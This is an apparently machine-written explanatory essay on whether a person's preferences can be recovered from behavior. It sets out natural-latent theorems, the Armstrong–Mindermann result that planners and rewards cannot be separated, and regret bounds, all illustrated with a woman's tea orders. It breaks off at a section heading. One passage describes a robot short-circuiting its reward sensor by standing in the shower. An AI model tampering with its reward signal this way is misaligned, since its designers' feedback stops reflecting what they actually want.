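# Whether a person's preferences can be recovered from redundant behavior

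## The question and the terms it needs

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists from questionnaires and experiments, and machine-learning researchers from recorded behavior, often because they hope to build a system that acts as the person would like. The same liking seems to appear in many of a person's choices, and in what the person says as well. Researchers have proved some theorems that seem to support the idea that this repetition is enough to identify the preference, and others that seem to rule it out.

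Marta seems to prefer tea to coffee. She orders tea in cafés, tells friends who ask that she likes it better, and once grimaced after sipping a coffee that a waiter had brought her by mistake. Any one of these would lead an observer to guess that she prefers tea. But suppose she works for a tea company and is keeping up appearances. Her orders, remarks and grimace would still agree, but because of her job. What would have to be true for an outsider to be able to recover her preference from her behavior?

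### Preferences, choices and statements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, so Marta can prefer tea to coffee whether or not tea is better. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, so she can prefer tea and still like coffee.

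A choice is an action, and it can differ from what the person prefers. In an example from the same entry, a dinner guest called Erna can have the last apple in the basket or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Anyone who inferred her preferences directly from her choices would have to conclude that the presence of an orange changes how much she likes apples.

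Beliefs also make it harder to infer preferences from behavior. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, explain a man's trip to Starbucks for a cappuccino by a preference for coffee together with a belief that Starbucks has coffee and the office has none. If his belief changed, he would not make the trip, even though his preference would be the same.

Statements about preferences can be interpreted in two ways, although they look more direct than choices. Marta's "I like tea better" could be more behavior, like ordering tea, or a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. If it is behavior, it needs as much interpretation as her order does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that statements can still reveal some preferences that choices cannot. For example, a person can prefer winning one lottery prize to winning another,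 but nobody can choose which prize to win.

Some economists would reject the distinction. Behaviorists, in Dietrich and List's sense, hold that preferences are only a way of describing patterns in what people do. Mentalists hold that preferences are real but, like electrons, not directly observed. For a strict behaviorist, the question about Marta has almost no content, because anyone with a full record of her choices already has her preferences. It is a real question only for a mentalist, who distinguishes what Marta wants from what she chooses or says.

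A mentalist still needs some reason to think there is one stable thing to find. In an example from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, a farmer may want a new hen to be third in the pecking order, but the wish makes sense only if the flock has a pecking order, with few or no cycles in which A pecks B, B pecks C and C pecks A. Wentworth (2025), in *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, holds that talk of a person's values likewise makes sense only if a certain pattern holds in human cognition, and that one could in principle test whether it does. Wentworth and David Lorell had described the pattern in an earlier essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, where they hold that a person's values are "a thing" exactly to the extent that the reward signals in the person's brain compress well as the product of one consistent valuation. They grant that the signals might not compress this way,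 in which case the skeptic about values would be right. An outside observer of Marta also can't see these signals and has only her orders, remarks and grimaces.

### Observables, latents and bits

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines terms for the hidden causes of repeated data. The observables, written X1, X2 and so on, are the parts of the data that a model predicts. A latent, written Λ, is an unobserved variable that the model uses to explain the observables. With a die of unknown bias, the rolls are the observables and the bias is the latent. With Marta, X1 could be this month's orders, X2 next month's, and Λ whether she prefers tea or coffee.

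Marta's behavior can be split in other ways. Two months of orders are a split by occasion. A split by domain would set her drinks beside her holidays or her reading, and a split by channel would set her orders beside her remarks. Wentworth and Lorell assume that two modelers agree on some split. For a person, the choice of split matters a lot. If Marta works for the tea company, her café orders and public remarks will share one cause, which may not affect what she drinks alone at home.

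Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable takes its possible values with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …).

An observer who thinks Marta is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee has one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy H(Λ|X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X, and it is zero when X determines Λ. Suppose people order the drink they prefer nine times in ten, and each order is independent given the preference. One order then reduces the observer's average uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47, and ten orders reduce it to about 0.003.

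This arithmetic looks encouraging, but it took for granted that people mostly order what they prefer. The orders did not supply that premise.

### Uncertain about whom?

For entropy to be useful here, the observer must start out uncertain about Marta's preference. If the observer already knows that she prefers tea, H(Λ) is zero before any evidence comes in, and every observable trivially "determines" her preference, her horoscope as much as her orders.

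So there has to be a probability distribution. It may describe one observer's beliefs about one person, or a population from which Marta is drawn at random. The examples in Wentworth and Lorell use an observer's beliefs. In one, Carol has a coin and no idea of its bias, so she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who saw only the second batch would have only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, nearly all of it from the chance that the coin is close to even.

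The figure depends on what Carol believes at the start. If she knew the coin was heavily weighted to heads, there would be no uncertainty to remove. If she knew it was fair, she would learn nothing about the first batch from the second, and nearly one bit of uncertainty would remain.

The same thing happens with people. Conditional entropy is an average, so it can be low for a population even if the evidence is nearly useless for a minority, perhaps those with faint preferences. A study that compares people with one another can also miss even the strongest preferences. Nearly everyone wants to avoid being burned, so that preference has almost no entropy across people and the study will not find it, though an observer who knew nothing about human beings would learn it very quickly. The opposite error is to mistake something else for a preference. Income or country of birth may correlate with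 tea-drinking across a population without being anyone's liking for tea. An observer getting to know Marta and a psychologist ranking a thousand people can therefore reach different answers about whether the same behavior reveals what a person wants.

### From wants to actions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, approach the matter from the other end. They start with everything a person does and ask which wants could have produced it. Their framework has three parts:

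- A policy, π, is the full rule that gives the person's action in every situation.
- A reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and stands for what the person wants.
- A planner, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's skill, biases and limits.

A planner–reward pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. In the café, R might give 1 to ordering tea and 0 to ordering coffee. A planner that always picks the option with the higher reward yields the policy "order tea". A forgetful planner, or one that copies whoever ordered first, could turn the same R into a different policy.

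Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function R from observed behavior. A copy of the person's policy π would reproduce their mistakes. A reward function is more useful when a machine has to do better than the person or act somewhere the person has never been. Researchers usually infer R by assuming that people act optimally, or optimally with some random noise, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people depart from this in systematic ways.

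Some ambiguity in R is harmless. Doubling every number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the ranking unchanged. But reversing every sign turns what the person wants most into what they want least. Scores can also represent preferences only if those preferences form a ranking. If someone prefers a first box of Christmas ornaments to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, no assignment of one number to each box can reproduce those preferences.

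### What "recoverable" can mean

An observer who claims to have recovered Marta's preference may mean only that they can predict what she will order from any menu. Such predictions are useful and often hard to make, but they need not involve any account of what she wants.

A different claim is that the observer has found a variable that Marta's orders, remarks and grimaces all carry. It has two values, which could be labeled 0 and 1. Predictable behavior does not guarantee that such a variable exists. Someone who followed an unrelated rule in each area of life would be perfectly predictable, but no information would be shared across all of their behavior. A variable that meets Wentworth and Lorell's conditions is unique up to relabeling, which means that any other variable that meets them over the same observables carries the same information, though its values may have different names.

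Direction specifies which value stands for wanting tea and which for avoiding it. The value 1 goes with ordering tea, but inferring that 1 means wanting tea assumes that Marta's planner makes her order what she wants. Erna, for example, politely declines the last apple even though she would like it. An observer who had never heard of politeness could record every such refusal, predict the next one correctly, and still wrongly conclude that she doesn't want the apple.

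### Two claims

The optimistic claim comes from Wentworth and Lorell. They call a latent natural if the observables are independent of one another given the latent (mediation) and each observable alone determines it, exactly or nearly (redundancy). They prove that any other model that makes the same predictions, and whose latents explain the dependence among the observables, must contain the information in the natural latent. The hope is that Marta's preference is a natural latent over her behavior, so that every competent observer would recover it.

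That application goes further than the theorem's usual examples of gases, dice and coins. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects the theory to human values, but through the concepts that people's values are about, such as friends and trees. Two minds might share the concept of tea in this sense, but that would not tell either of them whether Marta wants any.

The impossibility claim comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, who prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. They argue that a preference for simple explanations does not help, because a sensible reward function and its exact negative are about equally simple. To choose between them, an observer needs a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about which rewards or planners are reasonable that cannot be derived from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer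 knows the policy perfectly, so it can already predict the behavior and has nothing left to learn by watching.

### Which evidence bears on the question

Neither theorem settles what real people are like, so measurements are needed, and different measurements bear on different senses of "recoverable". Forecasting a person's unseen choices tests prediction, while comparing kinds of evidence tests whether they share information. Dietrich and List quote the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 named two indicators of what other people want: their actual choices, and their verbal or nonverbal expressions of satisfaction. They would add physiological and neuroscientific data. If these sources disagree about one person, they may share little information for a latent variable to capture.

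Direction is the hardest to check, because nobody has a record of Marta's true preferences to compare an inference against. With a simulated agent, the experimenter writes the reward function and can check whether an inference method recovers it. Success with a simulated agent carries over to people only to the extent that the agent's planning resembles theirs.

People's judgments of one another are another kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, even though the impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions that were not learned from observation. Studies of how people attribute wants can help show what those assumptions are. Agreement does not show that the assumptions are correct, since observers could all agree about what Marta wants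 and all be misled by the tea company.

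## What the natural latent theorems require of a person's behavior

Suppose Alice and Bob both watch what Marta drinks for a year and end up making exactly the same forecasts of her orders. Alice explains the orders by a taste for tea. Bob has never thought in terms of tastes, and uses a long list of facts about her upbringing, her tongue and the cafés near her office. If Alice could read Bob's list, could she work out whether Marta has the taste? Wentworth and Lorell ask this about any two modelers who make the same predictions with different latents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the underlying worry that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still describe completely different inner workings.

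Alice's model assigns probabilities to the observables X1 and X2 and to her latent ΛA, and Bob's does the same with his latent ΛB. The theorems assume that both models give the same probabilities to X1 and X2, that both divide the data into X1 and X2 in the same way, and that each latent accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2. Alice and Bob can differ in everything else. Identical forecasts are a strong assumption, since no two people who know Marta would forecast her orders identically. The paper's error bounds allow for imperfect latents but not for imperfect agreement about predictions.

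### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] × P[X2 | Λ].

If X1 is January's orders and X2 is February's, anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about February's orders from January's. Marta's taste would fail this test if a barista remembered her January orders and started making "the usual" in February. Her January orders would then affect her February orders directly, so her taste alone would not fully explain the resemblance between them. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information, in bits, that the observables still share once Λ is known.

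Redundancy requires H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every observable Xi. When ε = 0, each observable alone determines Λ. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the observables are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, and the latent is the bicycle's color, which a viewer could tell from any patch.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. A latent that copies all of January's orders mediates perfectly, because those orders provide no further information once the latent is known. A latent that never varies is perfectly redundant, because its value can be known without any data. A mediator must contain everything the observables share, even partially, while a redundant latent can contain only what each observable fully reveals. A natural latent must meet both conditions, so it exists only where those two amounts of information are nearly equal.

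### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem relates two latents, Λ and Λ′, which may be quite different. If Λ mediates between the observables, and each observable determines Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′.

They explain the intuition as a flow of information. Information can pass between X1 and X2 only through Λ, and each contains all the information in Λ′, so that information must have passed through Λ. The exact case also has a short proof. Λ′ can be computed from January alone or from February alone. Given Λ, the two months are independent, so the two computed values are independent as well. But the values are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ′ must be constant given Λ.

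In the approximate case the errors add up:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_red is the redundancy error, which enters once for each of the two observables.

Any mediator determines any redundant latent over the same observables, and a natural latent is both. Every mediator therefore determines it, and in that sense it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant latent, which makes it the largest of those. Two natural latents determine each other, so a natural latent is unique up to relabeling. If the latents are only approximately natural, each leaves a small, bounded amount of uncertainty about the other.

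If Marta's taste is a natural latent over her behavior in January and February, Alice can work it out from Bob's list, even if Bob has no word for it. The list mediates between the two months because it explains why they resemble each other, and it therefore determines the taste.

### Why nothing weaker will do

Could Alice get the same guarantee from some latent that isn't natural? Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can't, and the proof takes only a few lines. Bob is free to use any latent that mediates. One of his options is to have no theory at all and use January's orders themselves as his latent, ΛB = X1. Another is to use February's, ΛB = X2. If Alice wants to be sure of finding her latent in whatever Bob uses, she must be able to compute it from January alone and also from February alone. That is the redundancy condition. Her latent already mediates by assumption, so it is natural.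 (Without that assumption she could secure the guarantee with a constant, which anyone can compute and which explains nothing.)

The Bob who uses January's receipts predicts February as well as Alice does. If Alice's idea of Marta's taste includes how intensely Marta enjoys the first sip, and the receipts don't reveal this, then someone can predict perfectly without knowing it. The theorem gives Alice no reason to expect other good predictors to share any part of her idea that a single batch of behavior doesn't determine.

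### Carol's coin and Marta's orders

Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips give a numerical example of the theorem. The coin's bias mediates between the batches exactly, so ε_med is zero. The other latent is the median of the first batch, meaning the side that came up more often. The first batch determines it completely, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, which is ε_red. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. Carol gave that range a probability of 0.06, and within it she has about one bit of uncertainty about the majority, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

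By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound is looser than necessary because the first batch contributes no error. Counting each batch's error separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

The same result applies to Marta if tea stands for heads and coffee for tails. The bias becomes her long-run share of tea orders, and the median becomes the drink she orders more often. If an observer starts out as uncertain about her as Carol is about the coin, the numbers are the same. Any model that fully explains why her two batches of orders resemble each other must contain, to within 0.06 bits, which drink she ordered more often in the first batch. But a batch of a thousand orders takes nearly three years at one a day. Batches of 100 would leave about 0.18 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.058, and batches of 30 about a third of a bit.

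Neither latent in this example is natural to a good approximation. The drink she orders more often is nearly redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because it leaves out whether tea led the first batch by 510 to 490 or by 950 to 50, and the next batch will probably have a similar split. Her exact long-run share does mediate, but it isn't redundant, because no batch determines it exactly. Rounding the share is a compromise. Under Carol's assumptions, the batches have about 3.9 bits of information in common, and three candidate latents, each computed from the first batch, compare as follows.

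| Latent | Uncertainty left by the second batch (bits) | Information the batches still share (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The drink she ordered more often | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Her share of tea, in bands of ten percentage points | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| The exact number of teas | 6.1 | 0 |

If people instead come in types, so that every drinker is either a tea person or a coffee person and orders the preferred drink nine times in ten, the type mediates exactly. With two batches of ten orders, any other mediator determines the type to within about 0.005 bits. So a preference between two drinks can be an excellent natural latent if tastes are sharply divided, but a rather poor one if they vary continuously, even with a hundred times as much data. The theorems don't establish which case describes actual people.

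### Exact latents, approximate latents and batches

An exact natural latent exists only under strict conditions. Some function of X1 must equal some function of X2 with probability 1, and X1 and X2 must be independent given that common value. In a table with a row for each possible January (X1) and a column for each possible February (X2), the combinations that can occur must fall into separate blocks that share no rows or columns. The two months must be independent within each block, and the block's label is the natural latent.

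Behavior almost never meets the exact condition. A tea person who orders coffee one time in ten will order ten coffees in a row in about one of every ten billion batches of ten orders. Even that small chance joins the blocks, because the same record could come from either type. Applying the theorems to people therefore almost always requires the approximate version.

But approximate natural latents are easy to find. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that some simple latents are available for any pair of observables. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error equals all the information the observables share. A copy of X1 has no mediation error, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty about X1 that remains after seeing X2. If Marta's months shared only 0.05 bits of information, a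 constant latent, representing no preference at all, would be natural to within 0.05 bits. The claim that a person's behavior has an approximate natural latent therefore says very little unless the error is small compared with the information the latent carries.

A reader of Harwood and Gillen's post supplied an example where a natural latent is clearly more useful than these trivial ones. Two long strings of random bits have identical first halves and unrelated second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent. A constant would capture none of it, and a copy of either string would also include that string's unrelated half. If a preference is recoverable from redundant behavior in a useful sense, a person's behavior should look something like those strings, with only part of it repeating from month to month.

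How much behavior goes into each observable also matters. If each observable is a single order, the tea person's type has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, so the theorem's bound is 0.94 bits. The type contains only one bit, so this bound guarantees almost nothing. Grouping the same kind of orders into two batches of ten lowers the bound to 0.005 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same approach for 1,000 rolls of a die. Their error bound grows with the number of observables, so treating the rolls as two batches of 500 works far better than treating them as 1,000 separate observables.

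Their earlier work used a weaker kind of redundancy, which requires only that the latent can be recovered from all the observables except any one. The die's bias meets this condition, because any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. It fails the stronger condition over single rolls, since one roll reveals very little. In Marta's case, the stronger condition requires a taste that shows in every batch of orders, while the weaker one also allows a tendency that emerges only from the whole record, as long as it can still be recovered when any one day is left out. The weaker condition applies more widely but gives looser bounds. Grouping observables can turn the weaker kind of redundancy into the stronger. If the 1,000 rolls are split into two large groups, each group shows the bias clearly.

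### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell have also used both deterministic and stochastic versions of redundancy. The deterministic version, from their 2025 paper, requires each observable to nearly determine the latent's value (H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε). The stochastic version requires only that, once one observable is known, the other adds almost no information about the latent, even if the latent's value remains uncertain.

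A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrated the difference with a cold bathroom, where the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether a person gets goosebumps. If someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by looking at the person's skin, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, even though neither sign reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth replied that the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog. In Marta's case, the stochastic latent would be exactly how much she likes tea, and the deterministic latent would be some coarser grade of that liking.

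If a good stochastic latent always comes with a good deterministic one, then someone who thinks of tastes as finely graded can use the deterministic theorems without losing much. This is easy to show in the exact case, where the block label serves as the deterministic latent. The approximate case has been harder to settle.

Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August. One step, called resampling, replaces the latent with a fresh random draw based on only one of the observables. They believed that this could increase the errors only by a limited factor. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof to improve its bounds and found that this step was wrong. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples enough to show that the increase could be unlimited. In October 2025, Lorell's *Resampling Conserves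 Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* proved a version of the step with a different measure of the distance between probability distributions, but the original conjecture remained open. The error didn't affect the theorems about Alice and Bob, since their proofs don't use resampling, but it left uncertain how much generality the deterministic definition gives up.

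Harwood and Gillen then looked for counterexamples to the conjecture itself. For each distribution, they compared the total error of the best deterministic latent across all three conditions with that of the best stochastic one. With two yes-or-no observables, the worst ratio they could find was about 1.82. Searches over observables with three values each gave ratios clustered around 1.79.

In August 2026, a year after the failed proof, Lorell produced a new one with the help of language models that the proof checker Lean could verify. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to more than two observables. New examples also showed that the factor cannot be below 1.948.

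So the conjecture is settled, but the proven factor is too large to be very useful for a single preference. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, its deterministic counterpart is guaranteed a total error of at most 0.96 bits, and a choice between tea and coffee contains only one bit. If the true factor is near 2, as the searches suggest, that limit would be about 0.02 bits. Carol's coin is consistent with a factor near 2. Her coin's bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, since each batch adds half a bit to what the other reveals about it. The share in bands of ten percentage points has a total deterministic error of about 1.4 bits.

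### Two batches of meals

The discussion so far has split behavior by occasion, and the conditions are easiest to meet with this split. If an observer sees two months of Marta's meals, either month alone will probably show that she likes spicy food and avoids fish. At least the broad outline of her taste in food is then redundant over the two months.

If one batch contains the odd days of a month and the other the even days, they share Marta's taste, but also a week of flu, a visiting relative and a bag of oranges that needed eating. Mediation requires the latent to account for everything the batches share. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a system with two timescales suggests a better way to divide the record. If part of a system's state stays fixed over some stretch of time while the rest is thoroughly scrambled, the fixed part is an approximate natural latent between the start and the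 end of the stretch. For Marta, that means leaving enough time between the batches for moods to pass and leftovers to run out, but not so much that her tastes change.

Even then, her taste won't be the only thing that persists from one month to the next. Her budget, the canteen's menu, a doctor's advice and plain habit can too, and so would a stable bias. Because a natural latent is the largest redundant latent, it has to include everything an observer could learn from either batch of meals alone, which means everything steady about how she eats. If Marta eats lentils every Tuesday, both the lentils and whatever keeps them on her plate show up in both months, but the theorem gives no way to tell whether she likes lentils or can't afford lamb.

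### Meals and music

Now let X1 be Marta's meals and X2 the music she plays. Her taste for spicy food hasn't changed, but her playlists carry almost no information about it. If the taste contains one bit, an observer who has heard everything she listens to still has nearly one bit of uncertainty about it. The taste was redundant when X1 and X2 were two batches of meals, but it isn't redundant here, because what can count as redundant depends on how her behavior is split.

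The problem is worse for a whole set of preferences. Suppose Marta's life has ten domains, with one independent yes-or-no preference in each. However long an observer watches any one domain, it reveals only one of the ten bits. The older, weaker kind of redundancy doesn't help either, because if the observer leaves out food, the other nine domains don't reveal her preference about it. Real tastes aren't fully independent, but they would have to be very strongly correlated for someone to infer all of Marta's preferences from a single domain, such as her record collection.

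If a person's behavior is split by domain, a natural latent can capture only what the domains share, such as what her meals and her music have in common. That might be an appetite for novelty, if she tries both new dishes and new bands. It might equally be her age or income, which aren't preferences. A natural latent across many domains is likely to contain little information about her.

It seems more promising to look for many latents, each over its own observables, such as a taste in food over batches of meals and a taste in music over batches of listening. Another commenter on the stochastic-to-deterministic post proposed keeping track of them by listing, for each latent, the groups of observables that suffice to determine it. Strong redundancy then means that every single observable suffices, and the older kind means that every set with one observable missing does. The list for Marta's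 taste in food would include January's meals and February's meals, but no playlists. This approach gives up on finding her preferences as one object. It also leaves open how she would trade a good dinner against a good concert, since that comparison appears in neither her meals nor her music.

### Orders and remarks

Splitting her behavior by channel, with her orders as X1 and her remarks as X2, can exclude distortions that a split by occasion would let in. The price of tea affects what she orders every month, so it can enter a latent over two months of orders, but it has much less effect on what she tells friends she likes. Politeness may affect her remarks but not the orders she places alone. A latent that an observer can recover from either channel can't contain a distortion that affects only one of them. It can still contain a distortion that affects both, such as one caused by a job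 at the tea company.

In return, the conditions are harder to satisfy. The errors of the two channels add up in the theorem's bound, so a good record of orders can't make up for too few remarks. Ten orders from a tea person leave almost no uncertainty, but a single remark leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty if remarks match the speaker's taste only four times in five. Mediation can also fail. If Marta says "I always have tea" because she remembers ordering it, her remark depends directly on her orders, and her liking for tea no longer accounts for everything the two channels share.

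People reveal some of their most important preferences in decisions they make only once or a few times, such as choosing a career or whether to have children. The observer therefore has no second batch of behavior to compare with the first, only a single decision, influenced partly by chance, and whatever the person says about it.

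## Why behavior alone cannot separate preferences from planning

An observer who sees Marta choose a career only once has too little data to tell what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer still couldn't tell after learning her whole policy and how the world would respond to each of her actions. Her policy includes what she would order in any café, how she would answer any question about tea, and which career she would choose in circumstances that never arose.

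### Every reward function fits

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Marta might want tea, coffee or neither, and each of these preferences fits everything she does, given a suitable planner. Her behavior therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out a planner only if no reward function would make that planner produce her policy.

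An observer who reasons with probabilities runs into the same problem. The probability of Marta's behavior, given a reward function, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all possible planners. To calculate it, the observer needs P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

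Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning leaves some ambiguity about preferences even when the planner is known. Part of this ambiguity comes from observing behavior in only one environment, and an observer can resolve that part by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity between preferences and planning is worse because it can remain no matter how many environments are observed.

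### Five explanations of three drinks

Suppose Marta's policy covers only three situations. In a café she orders tea, at home she makes tea, and when a friend has already made a pot of coffee, she drinks coffee. Most people would say that she likes tea and is polite. The table lists that explanation and four others. All five produce the same behavior, but a machine that tried to maximize her reward would serve her different drinks depending on which explanation it used.

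| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | Best drinks by that reward (café, home, friend's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite tea-lover | Tea 1, coffee −1 | Take the higher reward, but at a friend's drink what the host has made | Tea, tea, tea |
| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Tea, tea, coffee, whatever the reward | Any |
| Greedy planner | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Take the higher reward | Tea, tea, coffee |
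| Anti-greedy planner | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Take the lower reward | Coffee, coffee, tea |
| Polite tea-lover, reversed | Tea −1, coffee 1 | Take the lower reward, but at a friend's drink what the host has made | Coffee, coffee, coffee |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. With the indifferent planner, Marta wants nothing and simply follows her policy. With the greedy planner, she is perfectly rational, because all she wants is to do what she does. With the anti-greedy planner, she is perfectly irrational and gets the worst available result every time. Anyone can build these pairs mechanically from any policy. Economists who treat choices as partly random have a version of the greedy pair. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an observer who sets the reward for each action to the logarithm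 of its probability will always fit the behavior perfectly.

The last row comes from a more general construction. For any planner p, define its negative, −p, as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Every pair (p, R) therefore has a twin (−p, −R) that produces the same behavior in every situation but assigns the opposite preferences. This includes the pair that correctly describes Marta. If she pursues what she wants with some ordinary human failings, the twin describes someone who pursues the opposite and almost always fails, succeeding only where Marta's failings lead her away from what she wants.

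Equally sensible explanations can also fit the same behavior. An observer could move Marta's politeness out of the planner and into the reward function, and describe her as a fully rational person who likes tea but likes pleasing her hosts more. A machine acting on this explanation would leave her with the coffee at her friend's house, while one acting on the first row of the table would bring her tea.

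### How much a wrong choice could cost

Regret measures the harm from acting on the wrong reward function. Let V(π, R) be the total reward, according to R, that someone who follows policy π can expect, and let V*(R) be the most that any policy could earn. Then

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a lower bound on regret that Armstrong and Mindermann also use. Whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

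The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse, as the three drinks illustrate. Suppose tea is worth 1 to Marta and coffee −1, and a machine serves her one drink in each of the three situations. The largest possible regret is 6, which occurs if the machine serves coffee every time, for a total of −3 instead of 3. If it serves tea twice and coffee once, the total is 1 and the regret is 2. Under the reverse preference, the same drinks total −1 and the regret is 4. The two regrets add up to 6 for any choice of drinks, because whatever the machine gains under one reward function it loses under the other. The larger regret must therefore be at least 3.

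A machine can limit its worst-case expected regret to 3 by tossing a coin for each drink. If it chooses any fixed list instead, its regret could be 6, since Marta might dislike every drink on the list. Knowing her policy doesn't reduce this risk, because her policy is consistent with every reward function.

Everitt and colleagues considered a different problem, in which a robot's reward sensor may be faulty. Standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the highest possible reading, which the designers would call false. But if every kind of fault is possible, the readings are equally consistent with a world where the shower is truly good and the reading for baking cakes is false. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper noted that the planner has the same role as the faulty sensor, since each turns the true reward into the observed data, and concluded that this portion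 of the paper added little. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a similar result, that if the set of possible reward functions is varied enough, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the attainable value.

These are worst cases over all reward functions, including ones that nobody would attribute to Marta, so they don't imply that a machine guessing what she wants would usually do badly. An observer who finds it absurd that she hates every drink she orders can dismiss most of the danger, but that judgment is a normative assumption, and her policy supports it no more than its opposite.

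### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is an argument that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not eliminate the degenerate pairs. This is surprising because the pairs look contrived, and many impossibility results of this kind disappear once the observer favors simpler explanations.

One measure of an explanation's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. An observer can turn these lengths into probabilities by halving an explanation's prior weight for each extra bit.

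Suppose Marta visits a thousand friends, who serve a variety of drinks. "She likes tea and is polite" is much shorter than a list of everything she drinks, but a program for the indifferent planner doesn't have to store that list. It can contain the rule "tea, unless the host has made something else", which is just as short and doesn't mention what she wants. Whenever a sensible explanation compresses the behavior, a degenerate one can compress it in the same way, so simplicity doesn't favor the sensible one.

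The general proof works the same way:

1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy.
2. Apply p to R, which gives the policy π.
3. Build a degenerate pair from π. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that always outputs π and attach a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does, and attach a planner that takes the highest reward. For the anti-greedy pair, put a minus sign in front of both parts of the greedy one.

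Each step needs only a short piece of code. For example, choosing the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison. If the steps together never add more than c bits, every degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest pair that fits.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation of Marta and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Choosing the simplest explanation would then give the right answer, but only because the language's inventor had built it in. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express a short list of basic operations briefly. The operations are applying a planner to a reward function, negating both, turning a policy into an indifferent planner or into a reward for following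 it, and attaching a zero reward or a greedy planner. They give no value for c and require only that it seem intuitively low. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

Explanations of "comparable complexity" can still differ greatly in probability if c is large. If each extra bit halves the weight, an explanation that is 20 bits simpler is about a million times more probable. The same reviewer complained that the constant in the submitted version could be large and asked for an upper limit on it.

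A large c wouldn't help much in ruling out the twin with reversed wants, though. Negating both halves of a pair adds at most c bits, and negating them again restores the original, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits. Nothing suggests that the shorter pair will be the true one. A language with a built-in command for finding the largest number might make "Marta takes the best drink" a few bits shorter than "Marta takes the worst drink", while one with a command for finding the smallest number might do the reverse. If we chose the shorter pair, our conclusion about whether Marta likes tea would therefore depend on which language we used.

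### Other measures of simplicity

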